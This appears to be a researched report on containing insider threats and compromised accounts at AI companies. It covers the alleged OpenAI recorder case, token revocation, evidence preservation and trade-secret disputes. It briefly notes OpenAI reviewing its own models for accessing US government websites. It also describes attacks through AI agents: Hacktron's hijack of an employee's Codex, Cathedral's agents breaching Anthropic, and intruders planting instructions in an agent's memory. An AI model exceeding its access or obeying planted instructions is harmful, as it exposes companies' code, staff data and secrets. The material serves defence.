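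OpenAI said the recorder was sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a data-transfer method meant to evade monitoring. It also said its own AI models had helped identify the employee who planted it. The recorder in the FBI's photograph carries the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells electronic parts to hobbyists, and the Financial Times report relayed by Antena 3 describes the device as rudimentary. A cheap microphone can record a meeting well, so neither description helps much in judging the danger.

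Antena 3 also reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings on his personal laptop, and attributes them to the device behind the television. If the other dates are right, that device was in the room only from September 28 to 30 and could have recorded at most 72 hours. Prosecutors say he recorded meetings over three weeks in September, so there was probably another recorder or an earlier hiding place. His phone allegedly contained photographs of at least one other concealed recorder.

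### From detention to bail

The defence has disputed the case from the start. Alfozan's first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the flight was prepaid (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). He also pointed out that prosecutors had charged his client under a general law on recording, not with sharing trade secrets. Alfozan had been due to start two months of parental leave in October, which could innocently explain a long trip with his wife and baby, but not a one-way ticket.

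In an October 18 memorandum, prosecutors asked the court to keep the engineer in custody. They said his wife and son had left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets bought by a Saudi military official. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both. The defence replied that he had a US citizenship interview on November 6 and would put up $1 million in assets. On October 19, Judge Alex Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court and ordered him held. The next hearing was due on November 6.

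He was still in custody later in November, when his lawyers again asked for bail. Antena 3 reports that the lawyers described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Prosecutors responded with their most detailed allegations so far. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that they said he had used AI to transcribe the recordings, renamed the files according to their contents and uploaded some to Dropbox. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia.

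The prosecutors then told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On November 24 Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse remarked that the case so far involved "no spy story", as reported in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one device, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Prosecutors may reconcile the two statements on the grounds that he could have had the material without stealing it. His trial is due to begin on January 20, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

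The ruling is a warning to companies as well as prosecutors. An employer may have good grounds to restrict someone who apparently hid a recorder in its offices. It does not also need a theory about foreign spies, which may turn out to be wrong.

### What nine days gained and risked

Nine days passed between the discovery of the recorder and the arrest, and the wait clearly helped the investigation. On September 30 OpenAI had the recorder but no footage of anyone installing it. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports from the complaint that cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. That is suspicious, but he may only have been walking past. Film of him looking behind that television is much stronger evidence, and so is a similar recorder in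 a bag with his wallet.

He also seems not to have expected the arrest. His lawyer said the search and arrest surprised him, and investigators later reported finding hundreds of recordings on his computer. If OpenAI had dismissed him a week earlier, he would have had a week to delete them.

But the risks were serious. On October 5 he was still in the building and allegedly had a second recorder. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to hide more recorders around the office. Moving sensitive conversations out of one room would not have protected meetings in other rooms unless the company searched those too.

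Forlini treats the suspected employee's entry on October 5 as a continuing failure of security. That is right if OpenAI had already closed that part of the office to him. But the company may not have known whom to restrict until the camera filmed him, or it may have let him in deliberately to see what he would do. The published accounts give no dates for the restrictions, so they don't settle this. His presence in the office suggests that OpenAI put him on leave and took his equipment only afterwards, in the four days before the arrest.

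Those four days were probably the most dangerous part of the wait. The recorder was no longer behind the television when he looked, so from then on he had reason to think somebody had found it. A suspect who knows this may destroy evidence or leave the country, and the main argument for waiting no longer applies. OpenAI should have cut off his access to the building and all its systems that day, and perhaps it did. Replacing the recorder with a harmless copy might have kept the discovery secret for longer.

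The FBI arrested him three days before his flight. In their October memorandum, prosecutors cited an earlier case in which a former Twitter employee, accused of helping Saudi officials, left the United States before they could charge him. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia. A company that waits for investigators to gather evidence should ask them early about the suspect's travel plans, which its own logs may not show.

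### A meeting room is not a repository

Restricting access in the usual order would have done little to stop the conduct that prosecutors describe. Without access to the weights, production systems or any repository, Alfozan could still have hidden a microphone. He allegedly relied on the tools that are usually restricted last. According to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and the places where executives met outside partners.

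If the company suspects an employee of eavesdropping, it should first restrict their access to the executive floor, the calendars and any AI assistant that can search those calendars. Closing the executive floor to a suspect disrupts little work, because few engineers need access to it and most should never have had it.

Technical controls on data would also have missed much of the alleged theft. Prosecutors say he had modified the recorder so that no data could pass between it and the television, so blocking data on the USB port would have made no difference. He apparently used the port only for power. He allegedly kept the recordings on his personal laptop and some of them on Dropbox, where OpenAI's limits on its own servers would not apply.

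This makes OpenAI's assurance less comforting, because it covers only weights, source code and customer data and could be true even if he recorded dozens of meetings. Executives also used the room to brief government officials and business partners, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026).

Protecting a room takes physical measures, such as a lock that opens only for named people, a camera at the door and regular searches for hidden devices. OpenAI's search found the recorder about two days after he allegedly installed it. But prosecutors say the recording had gone on for most of September, so earlier searches either missed a device or didn't cover the right rooms. If a company searches a room once a month, a recorder hidden there on a random day will run for an average of about 15 days before the next search.

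## Containing a stolen account while its owner keeps working

On Saturday afternoon the engineer calls back. She has been at a wedding since Friday lunchtime with her phone off, and she says she copied nothing. If that is true, somebody else controls her account, and staged restriction is the wrong response.

Quietly narrowing access works on a suspect who may not notice, but an intruder who loses one repository will probably guess why and can use the rest of the account to set up another way in. The officer should therefore remove all of the account's access at the same time. This can disrupt an innocent owner's work less than a staged restriction would, because the company can give her a new laptop and new credentials within hours, whereas a suspect has to wait for the investigation to end.

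Keeping the response secret from the engineer who owns the account rarely helps, because she knows which sessions were hers, which of her programs should be running and whether she approved an odd sign-in request last week. To avoid alerting the intruder, who may be reading her email and chat, the security officer should phone her. He should use the number in her personnel file, since the intruder could have changed the one in her account profile. He also has to confirm her identity, most safely by meeting her in person, because an intruder might call the security team and ask for new credentials in her name.

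### Why a new password is not enough

When an engineer signs in, the sign-in system checks her password and hardware key once and gives her browser a token, which the browser sends with every later request. The services she uses check only the token, so anyone who copies it can use her account without signing in, often even after she changes her password.

Many systems issue two tokens. An access token gives access to the services and might last an hour, while a refresh token obtains new access tokens for days or weeks. If the officer cancels only the access token, the intruder can use the refresh token to get another. Cancelling only the refresh token may leave the intruder with access until the access token expires, because some services check a token's expiry time but don't check with the sign-in system that it is still valid. An hour is almost long enough to copy the compressed trillion-parameter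 model at one gigabit per second, so the servers that hold the weights should check every request with the sign-in system.

In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron got into OpenAI without an employee's password. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they first took control of OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on another company's software, Discourse. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. According to C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude*, the sign-in tokens carried more permissions than a forum needs and also opened those people's accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One employee had connected Codex to the company's code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the monorepo, to prove they could reach it.

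They controlled the forum by 6 a.m. UTC on July 25 and sent OpenAI a report between 8 and 10 a.m. They took over the employee's account that afternoon, several hours after the report, and stopped at about 3:30 p.m. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 10:49 p.m. A thief would presumably have had much longer before a fix, because he would not have sent a report.

Changing the employee's password would have helped little while the flaw remained, because the intruder could probably have taken another token the next time the employee signed in to the forum. OpenAI had to repair the sign-in system and cancel the tokens it had already issued, and it said it did both, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*.

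rootxharsh and colleagues say they avoided learning anything sensitive, though the connected accounts could in theory have given them GitHub, Slack and email. OpenAI's own review found limited reads of metadata and of commits, which are records of changes to code, C5N reports. Both statements can be true if Codex read those records in order to propose the change. The Indian Express calls the work an authorised test, but OpenAI told the researchers that its reward programme explicitly excluded testing against the forum. It paid them $6,500 for finding the flaw in its sign-in system.

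### From open sessions to a clean laptop

The most detailed account by an AI company of containing compromised accounts is OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (May 13, 2026). Attackers had hidden malware in TanStack, a widely used free code library. The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole some credentials from repositories those employees could open. According to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, the wider campaign sought access tokens for code-sharing sites, cloud credentials, server login keys and the settings files where developers often keep passwords. Changing an employee's password does not replace any of these.

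The officer should end every session on every device and block new sign-ins at the same time. Otherwise an intruder who also has the password can sign in again.

**Tokens and keys.** He then cancels the refresh tokens, the access keys and the account's connections to other services. The connections are easy to forget. An employee's link between Codex and GitHub, for example, has its own token, which may still work after the employee's ChatGPT session has ended.

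Security software can cut the engineer's laptop off from everything except the security team's server. The engineer should stop using the laptop and leave it as it is until someone has made a forensic image. If malicious software is running on it, the intruder will get any new password she types there.

The company has to replace every password, key and certificate that the account could read, including those it has no record of anyone opening, because a missing log entry is weak evidence that nobody read a file. OpenAI sensibly replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories, even though it found that the attackers had taken only "limited credential material".

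How long it takes to replace secrets depends on how the company divided its code. Suppose each of the example company's 200 projects contains two secrets, and each secret takes 15 minutes to replace.

- Ordinary engineer with access to 15 projects: 30 secrets, or 7.5 hours
- Any engineer, if the code is undivided: 400 secrets, or 100 hours

One person could finish the smaller job on Saturday. The larger one would take more than two working weeks, so the company would have to start with the secrets that give access to production systems and the weights. In the meantime, an intruder would still have working keys to the rest.

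People also paste secrets into chat. OpenAI says a hacker reached its company-wide Slack channels in 2023. Any ordinary employee's account would have been enough to read them, though NDTV does not report how the hacker got in. A company in that position should search the channels for passwords and keys and replace any it finds, though it cannot replace technical details about a model.

Canceling some secrets immediately can disrupt customers. The repositories in the TanStack case held signing certificates, which computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Revoking the Mac certificate immediately could have stopped customers from downloading genuine apps or opening them for the first time. OpenAI first blocked the certificate from being used to get new software through Apple's security check, and delayed the full revocation until June 12, 30 days after the announcement. It said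 it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. A fake app could still have run if a user deliberately overrode the Mac's warning, but that risk was small compared with breaking the genuine apps for many customers.

**New accounts and rules.** An intruder who expects to lose the account may create a second one, register his own phone to verify his logins, add a key to a server or set a rule that forwards the engineer's email to him. He may also change the code that builds the company's software to send him the new secrets. The officer should quickly check for other accounts that can read the secrets before replacing them, and search more thoroughly afterwards. OpenAI temporarily restricted the release of new code while it examined what the affected users and credentials had done.

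The engineer whose account was stolen gets a clean laptop and a new hardware key, preferably in person. The company should give her the access she needs now instead of copying her old permissions, some of which she probably no longer uses. If it keeps a few clean laptops ready, she can be back at work the same day.

This description of the incident comes from OpenAI itself, though the company did bring in an outside forensics firm. OpenAI says it found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no sign that the attackers came back. It also admits that the two devices lacked new settings that would have blocked the download. The company had begun introducing those settings after an earlier incident but had not yet applied them to every device.

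### Programs, suppliers and agents

Programs often have their own accounts, called service accounts. The program that makes a company's nightly backups may sign in with a key that nobody has changed for years, and there is no owner to phone when the account is used oddly. The company needs to name a person responsible for each service account, who knows which programs use it. Misuse can be easier to spot than on an employee's account, because a backup program normally does the same thing every night and would not normally need to search research documents.

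To replace a key that programs use without interrupting work, the company issues a second key, moves the programs to it and then cancels the first. This may take days. If an intruder is already using the first key, the company should cancel it immediately, even if this causes a missed backup.

A contractor's laptop may belong to another firm. In that case, the company can end the contractor's sessions within minutes, but it needs the other firm's help to isolate the laptop or find out what happened on it. The contract should require that help and give a phone number that someone answers at weekends.

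The company has even less control when the supplier runs the whole environment. In April 2026 the press reported unauthorised use of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. A company can respond by cancelling the vendor's credentials, but if all the vendor's staff share one key, this also stops the honest ones from working. If each person had a separate key, the company could cancel only the misused key.

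Flaws in a supplier's software can let an intruder in even if every employee has been careful. The AI startup Cathedral told Anthropic in early October 2026 that it had got into the company's systems, according to Inc. Russia, citing the Washington Post. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Cathedral's claim that its AI agents took less than 12 hours to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages through flaws in business software. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems. It said nobody reached its source code or model weights, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

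Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it "shut off their access the same day". This could mean the day of the alert or the day of the report. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that the monitoring did not stop Cathedral from reading salaries and transcripts. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers had confirmed the repairs. That was the right step, because new passwords for Anthropic's staff would not have repaired the suppliers' software.

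Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government, and Anthropic has said that the start-up exaggerated the national-security implications and didn't disclose everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and said that Anthropic could have done much better. The dispute over disclosure matters most for containment, because a company that doesn't know everything an intruder did has to replace all the secrets he could have read, even if the intruder was friendly.

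A company can also drop the supplier, though this is much harder with a payroll system. OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its products after a breach at the analytics firm in November 2025.

AI agents often work with an employee's permissions, so whoever takes over the employee's account may get the agent too. Erik Avakian, a former security chief for the state of Pennsylvania, advises companies to start "with the credential" rather than the agent (quoted in Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*). He recommends listing every credential an agent can use and what each one opens, and giving agents their own identities and short-lived credentials. The company can then stop an agent without locking out its user, or lock out the user without stopping the agent.

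GitHub already lets agents use tokens that expire after an hour and work only on chosen repositories, but these tokens cannot limit which parts of a monorepo an agent can read. Plumb notes that GitHub's review rules limit what an agent can change but not what it can read.

PYMNTS's *Work Management Platform Slack Adds Claude Code* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude in Slack cannot open conversations or repositories that its user isn't authorised to see. This protects a company against an employee who is curious about material outside her permissions, but an intruder using her account has the same permissions and can use Claude to search everything they cover quickly.

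A newer version, Claude Tag, belongs to a channel instead of a person. Anyone in the channel can give it work, and it builds a memory of what happens there, according to TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack’s newest team member*. Closing a stolen account doesn't stop such an agent from doing work the intruder has already given it. The officer has to check what the intruder asked the agent to do, and search the agent's memory for instructions or false information the intruder may have left.

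### When the logs fit either story

The engineer's explanation may be false. Suppose the logs show that the copying came from her own laptop, over her home internet connection, in a session she opened on Friday morning. Malicious software on the laptop could have copied the files, but so could a program she started before leaving for the wedding, so guests who saw her there can't clear her.

The Hacktron case shows that an innocent employee can end up in this position. The proposed change to the monorepo came through the employee's own Codex, using a connection the employee had set up. An investigator who looked only at GitHub's records would probably have seen an ordinary request from a colleague.

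Her denial is weak evidence. If 95 percent of real victims and 60 percent of thieves would say that somebody hacked them, her saying so multiplies the odds that she is a victim by about 1.6. An officer who started at even odds would now put the chance at 61 percent. A report from her on Wednesday of a strange sign-in request, before anyone suspected her, would be much stronger evidence. Malicious software on the laptop would also help her case, though she could have installed it herself or let a friend use her account.

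Fortunately the officer can do most of the work without deciding whom to believe.

| Step | If an intruder copied the files | If she copied them |
|---|---|---|
| End sessions; cancel tokens and keys | Removes his access | Removes hers and stops programs she left running |
| Collect the laptop unaltered | May show how he got in | Prevents her from deleting files or traces |
| Replace the secrets the account could read | Makes his copies useless | Makes her copies useless |
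| Look for new accounts and access rules | Finds his other ways in | Finds hers |
| Give her a clean laptop with limited access | Lets her work | Leaves her little to misuse |
| Tell her all the evidence | Helps her spot what is wrong | Helps her fit her story to it |
| Restore all her access | Ends the harm to her | Lets her continue |

Only the last two steps depend on which explanation is true. The officer should ask her to describe her week, her devices and anything odd she noticed before he shows her the log entries. This does not harm an honest witness, and her answers are more useful if she hasn't seen what the investigators expect to hear. He should also ask her not to clean up the laptop or change settings herself, since a victim who is trying to help can destroy the evidence that would clear her.

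Deciding what she can access is harder, because the doubt about her may last for weeks. On Saturday evening she can have email, her calendar and ordinary code on the new laptop, but not the training repository or the weights. Keeping those closed to her during working weeks costs more than closing them for a weekend. If another week costs $100,000 in lost work and would avert a $10 million theft if she is guilty, keeping them closed is worthwhile when the probability of her guilt is above 100,000 / 10,100,000, or about 1 percent. Even if she is innocent, she may never be able to bring that probability below the threshold.

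The company can instead reduce how much a theft could cost it. It could let her use the training repository on a sealed server, like the kind RAND suggests for weights, where she can edit and run the code but send almost nothing out. If that cut the possible loss from $10 million to $500,000, and keeping her out still cost $100,000 a week, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent. The review group could then let her back in while it still had some doubts about her story.

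## Preserving devices, logs and physical evidence

By Saturday evening the engineer has a clean laptop and the security officer has her old one. The old laptop may hold the only evidence of whether the engineer or an intruder copied the training repository. It still works well, and the IT department needs a laptop for a new employee on Monday, so the old one could be wiped and reissued before anyone examines it.

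Preservation keeps devices and records in their present state so that somebody can examine them later, while surveillance collects information about what a person does from now on. The officer can preserve last month's logs without watching the engineer.

Recovering company property can conflict with preserving evidence. If a company asks a former employee to delete its files from his own computer, the deletion removes one copy but may also erase traces of where he sent others. It is safer to ask him to stop using the computer and give it to an independent examiner.

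### What a clean-up destroys

When an employee leaves or a laptop is infected, the IT department typically deletes the account, wipes the laptop and gives it to somebody else, which destroys most of the evidence.

Company laptops usually encrypt their storage, so a wipe can work by discarding the encryption key, which takes seconds and makes everything on the laptop permanently unreadable. The lost evidence can include the list of USB drives the engineer plugged in, deleted files that an examiner could have restored, and any malicious software that might have cleared her. Deleting her account may remove her mailbox and chats, and leave log entries with an identification number that no longer matches a name. Disabling the account stops sign-ins just as well and keeps the records.

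If a clean-up destroys evidence, an innocent engineer may lose more than the company does, because she can no longer prove what happened. The company also takes a legal risk. Under Rule 37(e) of the US federal rules for civil cases, a court can act against a party that failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records for a lawsuit it should have expected.

### Records that expire

The officer should suspend automatic deletion first, because it continues over the weekend. Suppose the company keeps sign-in records for 90 days, chat messages for 30 days and computing cluster access logs for 14 days. If he waits until Monday, he loses two more days of cluster logs from the start of the period he wants to examine.

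A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting relevant material. It should name the accounts, systems and dates it covers, because a hold on everything is expensive and keeps a lot of private information about people unconnected to the case. OpenAI had to comply with a very broad order in its copyright dispute with the New York Times. According to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025), a judge told the company on May 13, 2025, to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, notes that some of this material previously had a 30-day retention limit.

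The court refused to narrow the order a few days later, but in October it approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve logs as of September 26, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside. The law firm advises other companies to separate disputed data from ordinary systems instead of destroying it. An investigation of one engineer's account needs a far smaller preservation hold.

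The officer then exports the logs to storage that neither the engineer nor an ordinary administrator can change. He should keep the original format and note the time zone. Copying done at 10 a.m. in San Francisco in summer appears as 5 p.m. in a log that uses universal time. An analyst who missed the difference would think the copying happened during the wedding and wrongly count that in the engineer's favor.

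He should also export the list of open sessions before he cancels them, if that takes only seconds. The list may show an intruder's device and network address. If the export would take an hour, he should cancel the sessions without waiting for it.

### Whether to switch the laptop off

NIST's main guide to digital forensics, *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), advises examiners to collect the most short-lived data first, such as network connections and the contents of memory. A running laptop's memory may contain the key that unlocks the disk, or malicious software that was never saved to the disk. Switching the laptop off erases the contents of memory, but leaving it on gives a malicious program more time to delete data.

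If the laptop is on and an examiner can reach it soon, the officer should cut its network connections, plug in the charger and leave it running. If it is visibly erasing files, he should cut the power. If it is already off, he should leave it off, because starting it changes many files and may cause the drive to clear the space that deleted files occupied.

When the laptop is off-site, the company can lock it remotely, as Google did with Linwei Ding's about six days before its staff collected it. The management software may list "lock" and "erase" in the same menu, so whoever is on duty should know the difference to avoid erasing evidence. Some laptops restart when they receive the lock command, which clears their RAM. The security team can test for this beforehand on a spare machine.

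### Copying the storage and checking the copy

The examiner next makes a forensic image, an exact copy of the laptop's storage. Unlike an ordinary copy of the files a user can see, the image also includes the space where deleted files may survive. Where possible, the examiner connects the storage through a write blocker, a device that allows the data to be read but prevents changes to the original. At 500 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte takes about 33 minutes, and reading it again to check the copy takes as long.

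She checks the copy with a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from all the data. The most common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. For two files that contain only one word each, the results begin like this:

- hello: 2cf24dba…
- Hello: 185f8db3…

The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one letter gives a very different one. If the laptop's storage and the image have the same hash, the image is an exact copy. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, but people can do this with MD5, an older method that some forensic tools still offer.

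A matching hash shows that the data has not changed since the examiner calculated the first hash. It doesn't show who wrote a file or whether somebody altered it before then. A person who can change both the image and its recorded hash can hide the change, so the examiner should send the hash to someone outside the security team, such as the company's lawyer. She then locks the laptop away and works only on copies of the image.

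### Who held it and when

The chain of custody is the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), the international guideline on collecting digital evidence, recommends recording a unique identifier for the evidence, who accessed it, when, where and why, and any unavoidable changes they made. NIST's 2025 incident guide advises organisations to protect the integrity and origin of the data they collect, but leaves the methods for doing so to other documents.

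For the engineer's laptop, the record might look like this:

| Saturday | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 5:10 p.m. | Duty officer and engineer | He collects the laptop at her home, switched on, and photographs it; both sign |
| 6:00 p.m. | Duty officer and examiner | He hands it over at the office; both sign |
| 6:20–8:00 p.m. | Examiner | She copies the memory, then the storage, and records matching hashes for the storage |
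| 8:15 p.m. | Examiner and a colleague | They seal the laptop in a numbered bag and lock it in a safe |

The officer was alone with the laptop for 50 minutes. This doesn't mean he tampered with it, but the engineer's lawyer could ask whether he did, and a second person in the car could have been a witness.

### Training jobs, chatbots and checkpoints

AI companies have some records that ordinary guidance does not mention, and they lose many of them quickly because the volume is so large.

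| Record | What it can show | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Training-job record | Who started a run, and with which code, data and settings | The scheduling software clears finished jobs |
| Cluster access log | Which account reached which machine and files | The company keeps it only briefly to save space |
| Internal chatbot history | What someone asked, and which documents the answer used | The user deletes it, or it expires |
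| Agent transcript | Which commands an AI agent ran, and on whose instructions | The temporary machine closes when the task ends |
| Model checkpoint | The state of a model at one point in training | A script deletes older checkpoints |

Searching these records can take much longer than saving them. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI expected a review of misbehaviour by its own models to take months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed part of the delay on having to find information in huge activity logs. The review did not concern employees, but an investigator would have to use the same kind of log to find out what an engineer's agents did.

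A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model that lets training resume after a failure. A run that saves one every six hours for 30 days produces 120 of them, or 240 terabytes for the trillion-parameter model. The company can keep only the checkpoints in question as evidence, along with a list of the rest, including their hashes and the accounts that opened them.

The company has to count the copies of a checkpoint. If the logs show that somebody made four and the company can find only three, the fourth may be on a machine it doesn't control. Searching the company's storage for files with the same hash will find a copy that a thief has renamed, but not one that he has compressed or in which he has changed even a single weight, so investigators also have to look for transfers of about the right size.

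Imaging a server that holds model weights creates another copy of the weights. The image needs the same protection as the original, including the approvals that RAND recommends for copying weights, and should be included in the count of copies. It is often better to leave the checkpoint where it is and prevent anyone from changing it. OpenAI did something similar with a model involved in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. It said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from further research access, according to Quartz (2026).

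### A second laptop and a copied folder

The engineer's new laptop is of limited use if her unfinished work is on the old one in the safe. Most of her code is in the shared repositories, and she can download the parts she still has access to. The examiner can copy her notes and the changes she had not yet uploaded from the image of the old laptop. The examiner should copy only text and data, because a program could carry the malicious software to the new laptop, and should remove any passwords. The training repository stays off the new laptop while the engineer's access to it is closed. With the image finished by eight o'clock, the engineer could have a folder of these files that night.

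The engineer keeps editing her folder, so from then on there are two versions. Both may matter later. In a subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined "document" to include all versions, draft or final, and annotated copies. Before handing the folder over, the examiner should record its hash and the time so that Monday's edits can be distinguished from Friday's files.

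A team can keep working in much the same way. Suppose the engineer's account also logged in to one server in a training run. The company isolates that server and resumes the run on another, using a checkpoint saved before the first suspicious login in case somebody altered the code. Holding a server that costs $25 an hour for three days costs $1,800. Copying its memory and storage in an hour and then returning it to service costs $25 plus the examiner's time, so the company should usually do that.

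### Three disputes over taken files

Three recent cases show that much of the evidence is usually inaccessible to the company. None of the allegations below has been proved in court.

In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor, with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. According to the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, the sisters sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform, and the files later reached personal devices and two other employers' work devices.

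Google revoked Samaneh Ghandali's access in August 2023 after its systems detected her activity. Prosecutors say she then signed an affidavit stating that she had shared nothing outside Google, while she and Khosravi looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone provider keeps them. The couple allegedly kept opening the files on their own devices and photographed hundreds of screens over several months. Revoking her access protected what was still at Google but did not preserve the evidence in the couple's home.

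The charges include obstruction, based on false affidavits, destroyed files and hidden methods. Obstruction carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with 10 for each trade-secret count. The law applies to anyone who corruptly destroys records to keep them out of an official proceeding. It could therefore cover a manager who has a laptop wiped to hide a security failure, but not an IT worker who wipes one as part of the usual routine.

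Thirty months passed between the revocation and the charges. A company that deleted its logs after a year would no longer have had the relevant logs to give prosecutors unless it had placed a hold on them in 2023. When the Justice Department announced the arrests, the case was at its first stage, with a hearing on February 20 to establish who would represent the defendants.

xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025. According to IBTimes Singapore's *Who is Xuechen Li?*, xAI says it found the copying on August 11, in a periodic review of its security software, and asked him the same day to return and delete the data. That was a natural request from a company worried about a rival, but it was also a request to alter the evidence. In the lawsuit that followed, xAI also accused him of having deleted his browser history and system logs, presumably on the work laptop from which he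 had allegedly copied the files. A company that copies such logs to its own servers as events happen doesn't depend on the suspect to keep them.

xAI alleges that Li admitted on August 14 to taking files and covering his tracks, and that investigators later found further material on his devices that he had not disclosed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk’s xAI accuses former engineer Xuechen Li of alleged theft*. If so, the admission was incomplete, and only an examination could have shown that. xAI asked the court to make him return its material, open all his devices and accounts to the company and stay away from OpenAI while the case was pending. These were requests in a new lawsuit, on which the court had yet to rule in late August 2025. Li had not commented publicly, and OpenAI was not a defendant.

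In the third dispute, OpenAI alleges that a former Apple employee sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts on June 2, 2026, his last day after about six months at OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Apple de obtener información secreta* (2026). OpenAI says he then returned to Apple and later presented some of the material to executives there. Apple denies that the presentation took place and says it found no stolen files on its servers, Fakti.bg reports. Even if Apple is right about its servers, the files could still be in the personal accounts, which neither company can search without consent or a court order. OpenAI wants the court to establish whether its information reached Apple, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*.

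The allegation is part of a lawsuit that Apple filed in July 2026 against OpenAI and two former Apple employees. OpenAI calls the suit baseless, and as of mid-October the court had not decided either side's claims. Infobae reports that the judge had agreed to let Apple collect data from the two former employees' devices before trial. According to The Straits Times, Apple alleges in its complaint that one of the two, Chang Liu, never returned his company MacBook. If he returns it now, Apple should make an image of it before anyone signs in.

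OpenAI says its evidence begins with a departing employee's last day. A company can prepare for such a case cheaply by waiting, say, 90 days before wiping any departing employee's laptop. If 20 people leave each month, it needs about 60 spare machines.

### Did OpenAI's models solve the recorder case?

After the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging its conference room, OpenAI said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified the employee who planted it. Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026) adds that the models helped examine copies of the recorder's stored data and track how the data changed. Working on copies was right, but the contents were encrypted and security staff could not read them, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. Comparing encrypted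 copies can show that the data changed, but it cannot recover what anyone said in the room.

In Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, cybersecurity adviser Adam Pilton says that a human did the key investigating, that the models may have had a supporting role, and that AI companies "never miss an opportunity for marketing". He offers no inside knowledge of the case, but his view is compatible with OpenAI's statement because, as Tom's Guide points out, the company has not said that AI identified the suspect independently.

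The best published link between the recorder and the engineer is the recorder's MAC address, a unique identifier for a piece of network hardware. Prosecutors say a chatbot account associated with the engineer's wife sent questions mentioning that address on September 27 and 28, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026). Anybody with the recorder and the chat records could have matched the two with an ordinary text search, without a powerful model. Prosecutors have not named the chatbot. If it was ChatGPT, OpenAI may have had the records itself, as Pilton suggests, and searching a customer's chats to investigate an employee would raise privacy questions.

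A model can still save investigators a lot of time, for example by recognising a circuit board or explaining unfamiliar code. Investigators should treat its answer as a lead and confirm it from the original evidence. Under ISO/IEC 27037, another examiner should be able to repeat the work, but a model may answer the same question differently the next day. The company should therefore keep the questions, the answers and the exact version of the model.

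Pilton also worries that OpenAI's staff may have destroyed fingerprints or DNA by handling the recorder. No published account says that they did. The risk was serious because the room had no camera when somebody planted the recorder, and traces on the device or the toilet paper around it could have shown who had touched it. Staff who find such an object should photograph it, avoid touching it and call the police before unplugging it. Unplugging it may also erase an encryption key from its memory. The device can keep recording if it is left in place, so staff have to close the room.

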